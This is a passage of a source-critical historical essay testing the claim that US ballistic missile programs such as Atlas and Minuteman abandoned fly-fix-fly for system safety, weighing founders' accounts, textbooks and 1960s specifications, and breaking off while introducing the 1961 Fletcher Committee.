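# The Story That Missile Programs Abandoned Fly-Fix-Fly: Who Wrote It, and How Well the Record Supports It

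## What the story says and what would have to be true

System safety engineers look for the dangers in a machine during design and try to remove or control them before an accident reveals them. The field took shape in US military programs in the two decades after World War II. Its textbooks usually begin with an account of its origins, in which the ballistic missiles that the US Air Force developed in the 1950s and early 1960s play a leading part.

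A current version of the story appears in the first chapter of Stephans's textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*, which O'Reilly has put online as *The History of System Safety*. Stephans writes that before the 1940s, designers dealt with the obvious hazards in their first design and corrected the rest as problems turned up in testing or in use. In aviation this became known as fly-fix-fly. Engineers designed an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until something went wrong or it crashed, the engineers corrected the fault, and the aircraft flew again. Stephans accepts that the method suited slow, low-flying aircraft, but says it would not work for nuclear weapons and space travel, because the consequences of an accident were too great and the systems "had to be first-time safe".

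Other authors give missiles the central role. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) traces system safety to the Air Force's early missiles, which often blew up, and to the Defense Department's conclusion that fly-fix-fly was too costly and, for nuclear weapons, unacceptable. The standard account is that missile programs found fly-fix-fly unacceptable and replaced it with system safety.

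This history matters in debates about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Some people expect to solve alignment by iterative design, which means trying a system, observing what goes wrong and correcting it. Their opponents answer that some failures would leave nobody able to make the correction, and missile programs that gave up fly-fix-fly would be a precedent for that view.

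### Fly-fix-fly, system safety and reliability

In its plainest sense, fly-fix-fly is a way of developing a machine by flying it, finding out what fails, repairing that and flying again. Leveson uses the same name for a slower loop, in which investigators reconstruct the cause of an accident, engineers act to prevent a recurrence, and the remedy eventually enters standards, codes of practice and regulations. The quick loop runs from one flight to the next within a test program, and the slow one runs over decades across a whole industry. A program could abandon either and keep the other, so it matters which one an author means. Leveson argues that the slow loop suits airliners and nuclear plants because their makers change basic designs very gradually, so past accidents remain a good guide. The slow loop does little about a cause that has not yet produced an accident.

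System safety starts with hazards. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that can injure, sicken or kill people, damage or destroy equipment or property, or harm the environment. Engineers list a system's hazards at the concept stage, work out how each could arise, and choose remedies in a fixed order of preference. If a liquid oxygen leak could feed a fire in a missile silo, for example, the best remedy is a design that needs no liquid oxygen in the silo. If that isn't possible, the designers add a safety device, such as a valve that shuts by itself. The next choice is an alarm, and the last is a written procedure for the crew. The engineers record each decision and revisit it whenever the design changes. The Air Force Safety Agency considers freedom from all hazards impossible, and defines system safety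 as optimising safety within limits of cost, time and military effectiveness, with somebody in authority accepting or rejecting the remaining risk.

Fault tree analysis is one of the discipline's best-known tools. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backwards, through AND and OR combinations, to the failures that could cause it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile launches by accident if two switches both fail or if one relay sticks. Each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, the relay has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sticking, and the failures are independent. The chance that both switches fail is 1 in 1,000,000, so the yearly chance of an accidental launch is about 11 in a million, and the relay accounts for ten of the eleven. An analyst can therefore see, before anyone builds the circuit, that adding a third switch in series with the other two would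 gain almost nothing. But the estimate would be wrong if the tree left out a shared power supply that could make both switches fail at once.

Reliability is a different property, the probability that a system does what its designers intended under stated conditions for a stated time. A missile with a dead ignition circuit is unreliable but safe as long as it sits inert on its pad. Leveson describes the opposite case, a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. On one occasion, a gearbox signaled low oil just after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low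 rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere, although every component had worked as specified.

Reliability and safety can even conflict. Leveson points out in *An Introduction to System Safety* that a tank with a higher bursting pressure will rupture less often but may do more damage when it does. The share of a missile's test flights that succeed measures its reliability, but cannot by itself show whether the missile was safe for the people who handled it.

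### The missiles and the organisations

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a warhead to another continent. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, and it coasts the rest of the way. Convair built the first American ICBM, Atlas. According to a chronology in Air & Space Forces Magazine, its designers settled its configuration in December 1954, reducing the number of engines from five to three. The last version, Atlas F, was stored in an underground silo and raised to the surface by elevator for launch. Martin built Titan, a second liquid-fuelled ICBM, as a backup in case Atlas fell short. Minuteman came later and used solid propellant loaded at the factory, so its crews didn't have to fuel it in the silo.

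The three programs started from different points. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that earlier programs, such as the Navaho missile, had brought Atlas's engines and some other systems close to their final form. Its author counts only Titan and Minuteman as true systems engineering, in which one group plans the whole machine and how its parts fit together.

The missile programs all used concurrency, the practice of developing the missile, its factory, its bases and its crews at the same time instead of in sequence. Leveson (2020) explains in *Safety III* that the Air Force expected concurrency to raise costs by causing many modifications and refits. But the Air Force saw nuclear war as the alternative, so it considered the extra expense a small price for saving time. Schriever (1957), in *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program*, called the effort the nation's largest peacetime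 military development program.

General Bernard Schriever ran it. His office, the Western Development Division, opened in Inglewood, California, in July 1954. Its name changes can confuse readers of the documents. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Mission and Organization*, an official history, the office became the Air Force Ballistic Missile Division in June 1957 and split in April 1961 into a Ballistic Systems Division, which kept the missiles, and a Space Systems Division.

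The division hired a private firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, for systems engineering and technical direction of the other contractors, under a contract concluded in January 1955. The part of the firm that did this work later became Space Technology Laboratories, and in 1958 the parent merged with Thompson Products to form TRW. Congress disliked having a profit-making company serve an agency so closely, and in 1960 the Air Force set up a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, to take over such work. TRW still remained the main source of systems engineering for missiles. Boeing assembled Minuteman, and its engineers took up fault tree analysis for that program.

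### Five claims

The standard account runs together five statements that a historian can check one at a time:

1. Earlier practice was fly-fix-fly.
2. Missile losses showed that it had failed.
3. The missile programs then gave it up for analysis before flight.
4. System safety specialists brought this about.
5. The systems became safer as a result.

Minuteman might have been safer than Atlas for reasons that had nothing to do with safety specialists. The fifth statement would then be right that Minuteman was safer but wrong about why.

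Claim 1, that earlier practice was fly-fix-fly, is a matter of degree, since even in Stephans's account designers tried to control the obvious hazards first. Test plans that relied on flights to find faults, with little calculation or ground testing beforehand, would support the claim. Extensive engine firings on the ground, component tests and reliability estimates before the first launch would weaken it. The evidence has to come from the missile programs themselves, because trial and error among aircraft builders in the 1930s does not establish that the builders of Atlas worked the same way.

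Missile losses alone cannot establish claim 2, because fly-fix-fly is working as intended when a test missile explodes and engineers then repair the fault. The claim also needs evidence such as the same fault recurring after a repair, new faults appearing as fast as engineers removed old ones, or accident reports that trace losses to mismatches between subsystems that no reasonable number of flights would have exposed. A failure rate that fell steadily from flight to flight would count against the claim. So would evidence that concurrency was to blame, because a fault costs far more to repair when dozens of copies of the missile are already in silos. The nuclear half of Leveson's argument does not depend on missile losses, because it was clear without them that an accidental nuclear detonation was an unacceptable way to learn.

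Claim 3 depends heavily on the word "replaced". The Air Force Safety Agency says that identify-analyze-control has replaced fly-fix-fly. Leveson describes system safety as emphasising analysis "rather than" past experience and standards in the 2003 paper, but "in addition to" them in the article for NASA. If analysis replaced fly-fix-fly, Minuteman's engineers should have found few faults in flight and changed little because of them. If it was an addition, they would have analysed more and gone on flying, failing and repairing. Flight records and lists of design changes could show which happened. All-up testing, which means flying the complete vehicle from the first test instead of adding one stage or subsystem at a time, is harder to interpret. Engineers might choose it because they trust their analysis, or because they want to learn as much as possible from each flight.

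Claim 4 credits safety engineers with the change in practice, so the first check is the order of events. The Air Force Safety Agency dates the system safety office at the Ballistic Missile Division to July 1960, so someone else must have been responsible for any earlier change. The candidates include Ramo-Wooldridge's systems engineers, who had authority over the other contractors; reliability engineers, who were hunting for faulty parts for their own reasons; and Schriever's managers, who introduced configuration control, a procedure for recording and approving every design change so that the hardware matches its documents. Contracts, memoranda and minutes would support the claim if they showed safety engineers forcing a redesign or stopping a test, and would refute it if they showed safety engineers arriving after others had settled the procedures.

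Claim 5 requires comparing outcomes, which means counting accidents the same way for each missile and dividing by a measure such as missiles in service per year. Even a large difference in accident rates would not show that Minuteman's safety program caused it, because Minuteman also had a different propellant. The aviation engineer William Stieglitz, whom the Air Force Safety Agency quotes, made the general point in 1946 that when an accident does not occur, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it.

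### Why it matters who tells it

Founders and practitioners of system safety wrote most versions of the standard account. An innocent reason for this is that the early work was secret, and for a long time few people outside a small circle of engineers and companies knew it existed. Those who were there understood the machines and could describe what they saw.

They also had a stake in the story. A safety office competes with other offices for money, staff and the authority to delay a schedule, and a history in which the older method failed and the new discipline succeeded helps it compete. The Air Force Safety Agency wrote its handbook for system safety managers and engineers, and before turning to history it argues that saving one aircraft would repay the cost of a safety program many times over. Leveson begins a paper defending the discipline against a critic by listing her credentials,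 including two books on system safety.

A witness with a stake in the story can be right, but the stake suggests which claims to check more closely. Colleagues could have contradicted a founder's report that a particular silo exploded, or that nobody on Atlas was specifically assigned to safety, and records can confirm such reports. No one could directly observe whether the discipline made later missiles safer, so a founder's judgement that it did needs closer scrutiny. A textbook that takes the story from an earlier textbook adds little evidence for it.

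Historians have positions too. A program history is a historian's account of a weapons program based on its archives. Its advantage over a memoir is that it draws on papers whose writers did not know how things would turn out. One example is Johnson's *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (2002), which uses the Air Force's historical collections at Maxwell Air Force Base. But the Air Force's own history program published the book, and Johnson had earlier worked as an engineer for Northrop and for Martin Marietta, the successor to the company that built Titan. He also says in his preface that he hopes to dispel myths about the deadening effect of systems management, so he too is making a case, though for the managers rather than the safety engineers.

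## Accounts by founders and textbook authors

Many of the people who first told the story belonged to one small society, the International System Safety Society. Rex Gordon, a founding member and later its historian, describes the day it began in the society's *Journal of System Safety* (2014). On 4 December 1963, about forty people met in a lecture hall at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. They were USC teachers, people from the Air Force's safety center, and people who handled system safety for nearby aerospace companies. C. O. Miller, the technical lead of USC's aviation safety school, had invited them to hear about a course the school ran under an Air Force contract. The course trained people to carry out MIL-S-38130, a new military specification that required system safety programs on Air Force aerospace and missile projects.

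After Miller finished, his colleague Roger Lockwood announced that he had obtained a California charter for an Aerospace System Safety Society, with himself as president. He invited anyone present to join for two dollars, and ten people signed the roll and paid. The Air Force had just made system safety a contract requirement, so the new members had work to do and a reason to explain why it was necessary.

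### The founders' careers

The International System Safety Society names Miller and Jerome Lederer as the main supporters of Lockwood's effort. Both came to the subject from aviation. According to the Arizona Aviation Hall of Fame's *Charles O. Miller*, Miller flew for the Marines in World War II, worked as a flight test engineer and experimental test pilot, and then directed safety research at a university. He later headed the aviation bureau of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In 1974 he founded a consulting firm called System Safety. The Hall of Fame credits him with developing system safety as a recognised discipline, while the Air Force Safety Agency writes that the concept "was not the brain child of one man".

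Lederer was a generation older. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Jerry Lederer* (2002) describes his work as an engineer for the U.S. Air Mail Service in 1926 and 1927, and then at an aviation insurer, where he tried to reduce losses through safety audits and bulletins. He directed the Safety Bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1940 to 1942. In 1946 a fire in the baggage compartment of a Lockheed Constellation killed five crew members near Reading, Pennsylvania, and the discussions that followed led him to organise the Flight Safety Foundation, which circulates the lessons of accidents among airlines and manufacturers. NASA asked him to set up a safety office for manned flight in 1967, after a launch-pad fire had killed three Apollo astronauts. Lederer therefore spent most of his working life finding out why aircraft crashed and telling the people who flew them, a slow form of what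 the standard account treats as the old method.

Others among the first members had closer ties to missiles. George Haviland, an Air Force major, was one of the ten who paid on the first day, and he became the Society's second president in 1964. George Ruff joined within months. Gordon was a charter member, and so was Willie Hammer, who later wrote textbooks. A William Rogers also signed, and may be the W. P. Rogers who published *Introduction to System Safety Engineering* in 1971.

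Gordon also made the earliest statement of the story from this group. Gordon (1964), in *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems*, told an audience of engineers that the need for a comprehensive approach to safety "has become apparent from costly missile mishap experience". This is a mild form of claim 2, that missile losses showed the old way had failed. Gordon worked in the field at the time and reached readers who could have objected. Gordon's abstract does not identify the mishaps or describe the practice that the new approach improved on. But safety engineers were certainly thinking about Atlas by then. *Safety engineering for the man* (1963), a paper given at a joint conference of the Air Force and industry in June 1963, half a year before the Society's first meeting, covered potential safety issues in the Atlas weapon system.

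Two more papers from the founding circle became the main sources for the official history. Ruff and Haviland presented *Early USAF Efforts to Develop System Safety* in June 1965 at a symposium in Seattle organised by Boeing and the University of Washington. Miller issued *The Role of System Safety in Aerospace Management* at USC in August 1966. The history section of the Air Force Safety Agency's handbook cites Ruff and Haviland for the first missile safety specification and Miller for nearly everything else: two aviation papers of 1946, the military safety centers, the first quantitative safety analysis, and the founding of the Society and its university courses. A 1990 Army manual supplied a detail about Minuteman contracts. Although the handbook first appeared in 1991, its history consists mostly of what Ruff, Haviland and Miller had written by 1966.

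The account is therefore close to first-hand for events around 1960, when Haviland and Ruff were working, but second-hand for 1946, because Miller was reporting what others had said at meetings.

### A phrase about aircraft

The words "fly-fix-fly" do not appear in any surviving title or quotation from the 1960s papers. Reed's *Keynote Address Delivered to the 1st International System Safety Symposium*, a speech of July 1973 that the Society republished in 2023, does not use them either, although they would have suited the occasion. John Reed chaired the NTSB, and Miller, who worked for him, had helped to plan the symposium. Reed complained that the national effort on highway safety still followed an "after-the-fact approach" and asked for a "predictive, first time safe approach" instead. He drew the same contrast as the standard account and used half of its later vocabulary, but he applied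 them to highway safety.

The earliest dated use of "fly-fix-fly" that the textbooks' citations lead to is from 1983. Vincoli writes in *Basic Guide to System Safety* (2014) that in the early days of aviation people often called trial-and-error design the fly-fix-fly approach. He cites Roland and Moriarty's textbook *System Safety Engineering and Management* (1983) and a book by Stephenson (1991). Brian Moriarty had been the Society's president from 1979 to 1981. The phrase sounds like hangar slang and may be much older, but a textbook from 1983 is poor evidence of what designers called their own method fifty years earlier. None of the later authors quotes a pilot or engineer of the period using it.

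Almost everyone who defines "fly-fix-fly" defines it in terms of aircraft, including Vincoli, and Stephans in the chapter on O'Reilly's site. The Air Force Safety Agency applies it to "systems design" in general and illustrates it with a diagram of the words fly, fix and fly. The surrounding page covers two papers on aircraft, a series of conferences on aircraft subsystems, and the opening of the missile safety office, but mentions no missile accident. Leveson's 2003 white paper is the one that applies the phrase directly to missiles.

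The missile explosions and the phrase "fly-fix-fly" seem to have reached the textbooks separately. In 1964 Gordon described costly missile mishaps, but his abstract does not mention fly-fix-fly. Stephans opens his history with fly-fix-fly but does not mention missile mishaps there. The standard account, in which missile losses discredited fly-fix-fly, combines the two. Later authors inferred that connection, so testimony for each part does not automatically support it.

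### The textbooks

The Air Force Safety Agency lists Rogers's 1971 book, Hammer's *Occupational Safety Management and Engineering* (1981), and Roland and Moriarty's book among those it consulted, but cites none of the three for its historical account. Roland and Moriarty had the most influence. Vincoli relies on them for the phrase "fly-fix-fly", for the emergence of a separate discipline by the late 1950s, and for Minuteman as one of the first missiles with a formal safety program. Lewis and Haug's *The System Safety Handbook* relies on them for the origins of MIL-STD-882, the Defense Department's general safety standard.

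A second group of similar accounts begins with Stephenson. Lewis and Haug's short guide for beginners paraphrases the 2000 edition of his book, page by page in places. Its history starts with trial and error before the 1940s, moves to nuclear weapons and space travel, and then lists developments by decade: MIL-STD-882 for the 1960s, a risk method of the Atomic Energy Commission for the 1970s, and "other agencies" for the 1980s. Stephans has the same opening and the same first three entries, and continues the list to the 2020s. His chapter must derive from Stephenson's or from a source they share. Braman's *History of System Safety* (2018), a paper for helicopter engineers, follows Stephans's sequence almost phrase for phrase, then adds a sentence about accident investigations that closely matches one in the Air Force handbook.

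Several of these authors held office in the Society. According to its own lists, Stephans was a director from 1993 to 1997 and Gary Braman, of the helicopter maker Sikorsky, was president from 2011 to 2013. Clif Ericson, another textbook author, was president from 2001 to 2003 and then edited the journal. Vincoli managed compliance for the engineering company Bechtel and wrote for industrial safety staff. In the 2014 issue that carried Gordon's history, Ericson recounted how a chief executive at the aluminium company Alcoa made safety his main goal and profits reached a record. He urged his readers to keep selling safety to management and to "use stories such as this to show that it really works".

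The table sets the main versions against the five claims.

| Version | 1. Earlier practice was fly-fix-fly | 2. Missile losses showed it had failed | 3. Programs gave it up for analysis | 4. Safety specialists did this | 5. Systems became safer | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1964 abstract | Not mentioned | Costly mishaps made the need apparent | Contracts now cover safety from design to operation | Presents a new engineering discipline | Mentions accomplishments, names none | A founder's testimony |
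| Air Force Safety Agency, 2000 | Yes, for systems in general | No missile losses mentioned | Yes: "replaced" | The engineering and safety community | Minuteman proved the concept's worth | Miller 1966; Ruff and Haviland 1965 |
| Leveson, article for NASA | No: each engineer looked after his own part | Yes: four Atlas F explosions and few successful launches | Minuteman had the first formal program | Systems engineering and system safety arose in response | Calls NASA's later practices very effective | None for the missile figures |
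| Lewis and Haug | Yes, for aircraft | Silo accidents "probably" supplied part of the incentive | Old method inadequate | The Air Force's missile division wrote the first requirements | No claim about missiles | Stephenson 2000; an Air Force document of 1987 |
| Vincoli, 2014 | Yes, for aircraft before the 1940s | Early missiles and rockets "blow up" | Yes: no longer feasible | Grew out of systems engineering | Yes, "in large part" | Roland and Moriarty 1983; Stephenson 1991 |
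| Stephans | Yes, for aircraft before the 1940s | Accidents too serious to risk; no losses cited | Old method inadequate | System safety "evolved" | Not mentioned | None in the opening |
| Braman, 2018 abstract | Yes, for aircraft before the 1940s | Not mentioned | Old method inadequate | The engineering and safety communities | Not mentioned | None |

Only Vincoli comes near to asserting all five. He is also the most candid about how far the change went. He writes that safety rules in industry usually follow a failure, and that people only sometimes foresee a failure and prevent it. He compares the usual pattern to fly-fix-fly and says system safety engineers use both approaches. By that account, the discipline added foresight to correction, so his statement that it "transformed" fly-fix-fly is stronger than his description supports.

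His evidence for claim 5, that the systems became safer, is weak. He credits the many successful launches since the early years "in large part" to system safety programs, but he does not compare programs with and without them. More launches also succeeded because engineers had more experience with rockets, and he offers no way to separate the two causes.

### Leveson's Atlas F figures

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT who sat on NASA's safety advisory panel when the space shuttle Columbia was lost, gives the most specific version. In an article for a NASA magazine, she writes that nobody on the Atlas and Titan programs was assigned to system safety. Each designer, manager and engineer answered for the reliability of his own component or subsystem, and problems at the interfaces between them went unnoticed. By her account, the Air Force put 71 Atlas F missiles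 into service, and over the next eighteen months four of them "blew up in their silos" during operational tests. Very few launches succeeded, and investigators traced a large percentage of the early losses to "deficiencies in design, operations, and management". She concludes that people learned from these findings to see safety as a property of the whole system, and developed systems engineering and system safety in response.

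Four of 71 missiles, about one in eighteen, were lost on the ground in a year and a half, which is an alarming rate for a weapon kept next to its crew. But the Air Force had already put these four into service, and they were destroyed in silos, not in test flights as part of a cycle of flying and repairing. Their loss shows that the development program delivered a missile that still had serious hazards. The figures don't show whether this happened because the engineers relied on flight tests or because the Air Force was building bases before the design had settled.

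Leveson's diagnosis also differs from the standard account. The fault she describes is divided responsibility, with nobody in charge of all the interfaces, and she does not use the phrase fly-fix-fly in this article. A team can have or avoid this fault whether it relies on trial-and-error testing or on extensive analysis. If that was the trouble, the remedy was to make someone answerable for how the parts fitted together, which is the job of systems engineering as much as of safety engineering.

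Leveson's summary of causes is hard to use as evidence. She doesn't say what percentage she means or how many losses it covers. Her categories of design, operations and management include most of what can go wrong with a missile, apart from faulty parts and acts of nature. So the finding is evidence against blaming random component failure, but it doesn't distinguish flaws that more analysis would have caught from flaws that only a test would have revealed.

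She makes another point that does not depend on the numbers. The Air Force had typically blamed most of its accidents on pilot error, but missiles have no pilots, so when one exploded, investigators had to look at the machine and the organisation that built it. This would explain why missile accidents, rather than the far more numerous aircraft accidents, changed people's minds. It also fits the careers of the founders, several of whom had spent years investigating crashes.

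Systems engineering cannot have been a response to explosions in Atlas F silos, because the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge to do it in January 1955, long before the Atlas F existed. Accident records are needed to determine whether the explosions came early enough to have prompted the safety program. The caption to the article's opening photograph makes a weaker claim than the text, describing the explosions as "one of the signals" that system safety engineering was needed.

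The article gives no source for the figures of 71, four and eighteen months, and its further reading list consists of three documents on an MIT website. Someone with the records could at least check these figures, whereas Vincoli's remark that early missiles blew up is too vague to check. Leveson told the story to support her recommendation that NASA bring back traditional system safety practices for Constellation, its program for returning astronauts to the Moon.

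She dates NASA's formal adoption of system safety to the period after the Apollo fire of January 1967. *The development of the Saturn system safety program*, written by Farish from inside the organisation, supports that date. It describes the milestones in building such a program at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center "since early 1967". The timing suggests that the fire led NASA to adopt a discipline devoted to anticipating accidents.

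### What changed in the retelling

Small changes of wording made the old practice look cruder. In Stephans's account, designers flew an aircraft until they detected a problem "(or it crashed)". Vincoli also presents a crash as the worst case. Braman's abstract describes an aircraft "flown until it crashed, then fixed and flown again", which leaves out all the ordinary testing in which a pilot lands and reports a fault. A reader who knew only that abstract would think that designers before the 1940s learned only from crashes. Lewis and Haug give a milder version, in which an aircraft makes a circuit of the airfield and is repaired if it breaks.

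Another change presents a judgement as a result. Stephans considered trial and error unacceptable for nuclear weapons and space travel because the consequences of an accident were too great. Lewis and Haug say that the method "had little success" in those fields, which implies that someone tried it there and it failed. Claim 2 needs evidence of such a failure, and here that evidence seems to have entered the story through a paraphrase.

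The account of the silo accidents also changed, but in the opposite direction from the usual one. Lewis and Haug's guide says they "probably provided at least part of the incentive" for the Minuteman safety program, crediting a 1987 Air Force document written some twenty years after the program began. Leveson states the connection without the hedge.

The most consequential mistake in these accounts is a date. Stephans, Vincoli, Braman, and Lewis and Haug all place trial and error "prior to the 1940s", but the missile programs that supposedly abandoned it began in the 1950s. If designers had given up the method by 1940, Atlas could not have shown that it was failing, and if the builders of Atlas were still using it in 1958, the date is wrong by nearly twenty years. These writers probably worked backwards from the idea of system safety, which they date to the 1940s, and so ended the old method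 there. But an idea in a conference paper doesn't end a practice, and Gordon found little detectable change in most traditional methods after 1946.

Vincoli's account of the discipline's origins is inconsistent within a few pages. He first places them in the aviation and aerospace industries, then traces the idea to "the missile production industry of the late 1940s". Schriever's missile office did not open until 1954, so Vincoli may have combined the papers of the 1940s, which were about aircraft, with the missiles of the 1950s.

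Official designations suffered as well:

- The Air Force Safety Agency says in one section that the first missile safety specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41, appeared in April 1960, and in the next section that it appeared in April 1962. BSD stands for Ballistic Systems Division, which did not exist until April 1961, so 1962 must be right.
- In the same handbook the exhibit also turns up as "6282" and, in one table, as "6341".
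- Lewis and Haug rename MIL-S-38130A "MIL-S-381308A". They call the general standard of 1969 MIL-STD-882B, and four pages later they correctly date the B revision to 1984.
- The Society appears in the handbook as the "Aerospace System Society". Lewis and Haug reverse its change of name, so that the System Safety Society "later became" the Aerospace System Safety Society.
- The International System Safety Society dates its own founding to 1962 in one paragraph and to 1 December 1963 in another, with a charter in February 1964. Gordon, who was in the room, says 4 December 1963 and remembers Lockwood announcing that he already had the charter.

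Most of these errors are harmless typing mistakes, but they show that authors copied designations without opening the documents, and that nobody corrected them in a small field with a keen interest in its own history. The wrong date for the exhibit, April 1960, is more serious. It would make the specification older than the Air Force's missile safety office, which opened that July, and a reader trying to work out whether accidents led to the specification would start two years too early.

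The Agency announces that identify-analyze-control has replaced fly-fix-fly. Vincoli, quoting a 1987 paper by Abendroth and Grass, gives the new formula as "identify, analyze, and eliminate", and eliminating hazards is a much more ambitious aim than controlling them.

### Other origins

The discipline's historians do not agree that it began with missiles. Gordon and the Air Force Safety Agency both start their accounts with two 1946 papers for the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences, a society of aircraft engineers. In January Amos Wood, an engineering manager at Boeing, described how an aircraft manufacturer should organise its safety program, with continuous attention to safety in design and what he called "advance and post-accident analysis". In September William Stieglitz argued that safety had to be "designed and built into airplanes", just as performance and structural strength were.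 He wanted manufacturers to give a safety group the same standing as their stress, aerodynamics and weight groups, because no ordinary engineer could keep up with everything known about safety. His paper was published in February 1948.

These papers contain most of what system safety later stood for, and they were about aircraft. Wood also asked for analysis before and after accidents as parts of one program. If he was the founder, the discipline began as an addition to learning from accidents. The Agency's summary supports this reading. It describes system safety as a call to build safer equipment "by applying lessons learned from our accident investigations" and, in the next sentence, as an outgrowth of dissatisfaction with fly-fix-fly. Applying lessons from accident investigations is a slow form of fly-fix-fly, so the two sentences are consistent only if the dissatisfaction was with relying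 on fly-fix-fly alone.

Another candidate is the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a piloted space glider the Air Force began developing in the late 1950s. The Agency, following Miller, says that the first quantitative system safety analysis was done for that program in 1958 because it posed unusual problems of emergency, rescue and survival. This was two years before the missile division had a safety office, and the aim was to protect a pilot.

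Hansen and Pitts (2005), in *System Safety in Early Manned Space Program*, also look to piloted flight. Hansen was at Oklahoma State University and Pitts in the Air Force Reserves. They study Project Mercury, which launched the first American astronauts on converted missiles some years before the Apollo fire led NASA to adopt system safety formally. But the name came into use around 1960, and a historian who looks for the substance before then can find it wherever engineers thought carefully about what might kill a pilot. The earlier a historian places the origin, the less the term separates system safety from careful engineering in general.

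Leveson gives more than one account of the field's origin. In the NASA article, she writes that nuclear power, civil aviation, chemicals and defense developed separate approaches to safety after World War II, each for its own problems, and she attributes system safety only to defense and space. In her 2020 paper, she says that safety engineering in its present form is at least seventy years old. That dates it to about 1950 or earlier, before any ICBM had flown, although safety engineering is a broader term than system safety.

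The rival stories matter mostly for claims 3 and 4. If analysis before flight came from aircraft engineers in the 1940s and from the pilots' side of the Air Force in the 1950s, then the missile programs adopted an existing idea. Missile accidents could still have been the reason it was funded, which is all that Gordon claimed in 1964.

### How far to trust the witnesses

The best argument for believing the founders is that they had information outsiders lacked. Haviland was a serving officer, the Air Force's safety center sent people to Miller's school, and the men who attended the first meeting handled safety for the contractors. They talked to the people who wrote accident reports when outsiders couldn't read those reports. A historian who works only from published papers would miss things that were common knowledge among them.

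The founders are also the best witnesses to their own motives. When Gordon writes in 1964 that missile mishaps made the need for system safety apparent, he is reporting what persuaded him and his colleagues. That they were persuaded doesn't settle what caused the accidents, however. An engineer who watched missiles burn might have concluded that the programs needed more analysis, more ground tests, slower schedules or better valves, and the founders drew the conclusion that matched their training.

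The agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on one another. Miller's paper is the main source for the Air Force handbook, and Braman's wording closely matches the handbook's. At least one later guide draws on Stephenson, as Stephans probably does, and Vincoli cites Roland and Moriarty. The only independent accounts that name missile losses as a cause are those by Gordon in 1964, unnamed Air Force authors in 1987, and Leveson, who did not work on the programs and gives no source.

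Some of the testimony goes against the witnesses' interests and so deserves more weight. The Air Force Safety Agency's handbook promotes system safety, yet it does not treat a lower accident rate in one aircraft as proof that the safety program worked. Gordon, writing as the Society's historian in 2014, said that the 1946 papers changed little, when he could have claimed that they transformed the industry. In his 1964 abstract, he made a similar admission when he promised to discuss how system safety might work with reliability engineering and "other recognized organizational elements engaged in safety related activities". So a founder himself described other groups as already established in the missile and space programs and working on safety when the system safety specialists arrived.

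## Specifications and safety studies written at the time

Gordon, Miller and the textbook authors wrote to explain a discipline to newcomers. In the 1960s the Air Force and its contractors wrote documents for everyday use, such as specifications to attach to contracts and studies of whether a particular missile could launch by accident. These documents are the best evidence on claims 3 and 4, that the missile programs turned to analysis before flight and that safety specialists brought this about.

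### The specifications of 1962 to 1969

Lewis and Haug list the main texts. In 1962 the Air Force published "System Safety Engineering for the Development of Air Force Ballistic Missiles", also known as BSD Exhibit 62-41. MIL-S-38130, "General Requirements for Safety Engineering of Systems and Associated Subsystems and Equipment", followed in 1963. The Defense Department adopted a revised version, MIL-S-38130A, in 1966. In July 1969 it issued MIL-STD-882, which set requirements for a "System Safety Program".

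The titles show how fast the idea spread. The 1962 text covers only ballistic missiles, and the 1963 title omits the word "missiles". By 1969 contractors had to run a safety program in addition to doing safety engineering. This fits Gordon's 1964 remark that contracts covered safety from design to operation, and it supports a modest version of claim 4. The missile division wrote the first of these requirements, and the rest of the military followed.

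Lewis and Haug give only the specifications' titles and quote none of the texts, so their list doesn't show whether the drafters gave a reason for writing them, cited past accidents or used the phrase fly-fix-fly. The accident records are the place to check whether the silo accidents that Lewis and Haug offer as a partial motive came before the specifications.

The Space and Missile Systems Organization's *Methodology for System Safety Analysis*, a 1977 Air Force standard for missile contractors, gives a much fuller account of what contractors had to do. Before designing its equipment, each contractor had to list the hazards and turn them into safety requirements. During design, engineers worked out how each component could fail and what would follow. They then drew fault trees for the gravest hazards, including inadvertent launch, accidental ignition of a motor and accidental nuclear detonation.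 They were to finish by the critical design review, in time for the Air Force to release the design for production. This matches the advance analysis described in the standard account, but the 1977 document came fifteen years after the first specification, and contractors' duties in 1962 may have been much lighter.

Better evidence from the early 1960s concerns a single hazard, a missile launch that nobody had ordered. Some people in Washington worried about this as the Air Force prepared to put hundreds of Minuteman missiles in unattended silos.

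### The Fletcher Committee

A Minuteman squadron had fifty silos. Five control centers, each with two officers, sent the silos coded orders through buried cables. When two centers had sent a launch order, the whole squadron fired, either at once or in a timed sequence. The planned force of 600 missiles could therefore be launched only in blocks of fifty, even if a president wanted to destroy a single target.

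Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to the Air Force about this inflexibility in 1961. In July the Secretary of the Air Force assigned a study group led by James Fletcher of Space General Corporation to examine both flexibility and safety. Its members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvard, Caltech, the Rand Corporation and the CIA, among other organizations. The group submitted its report on 27 September 1961, ten months before the first missile was due to be ready and about seven months before the first safety specification. The report survives in the Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee* (1961), a folder from the files of General Phillips, who ran the Minuteman program.

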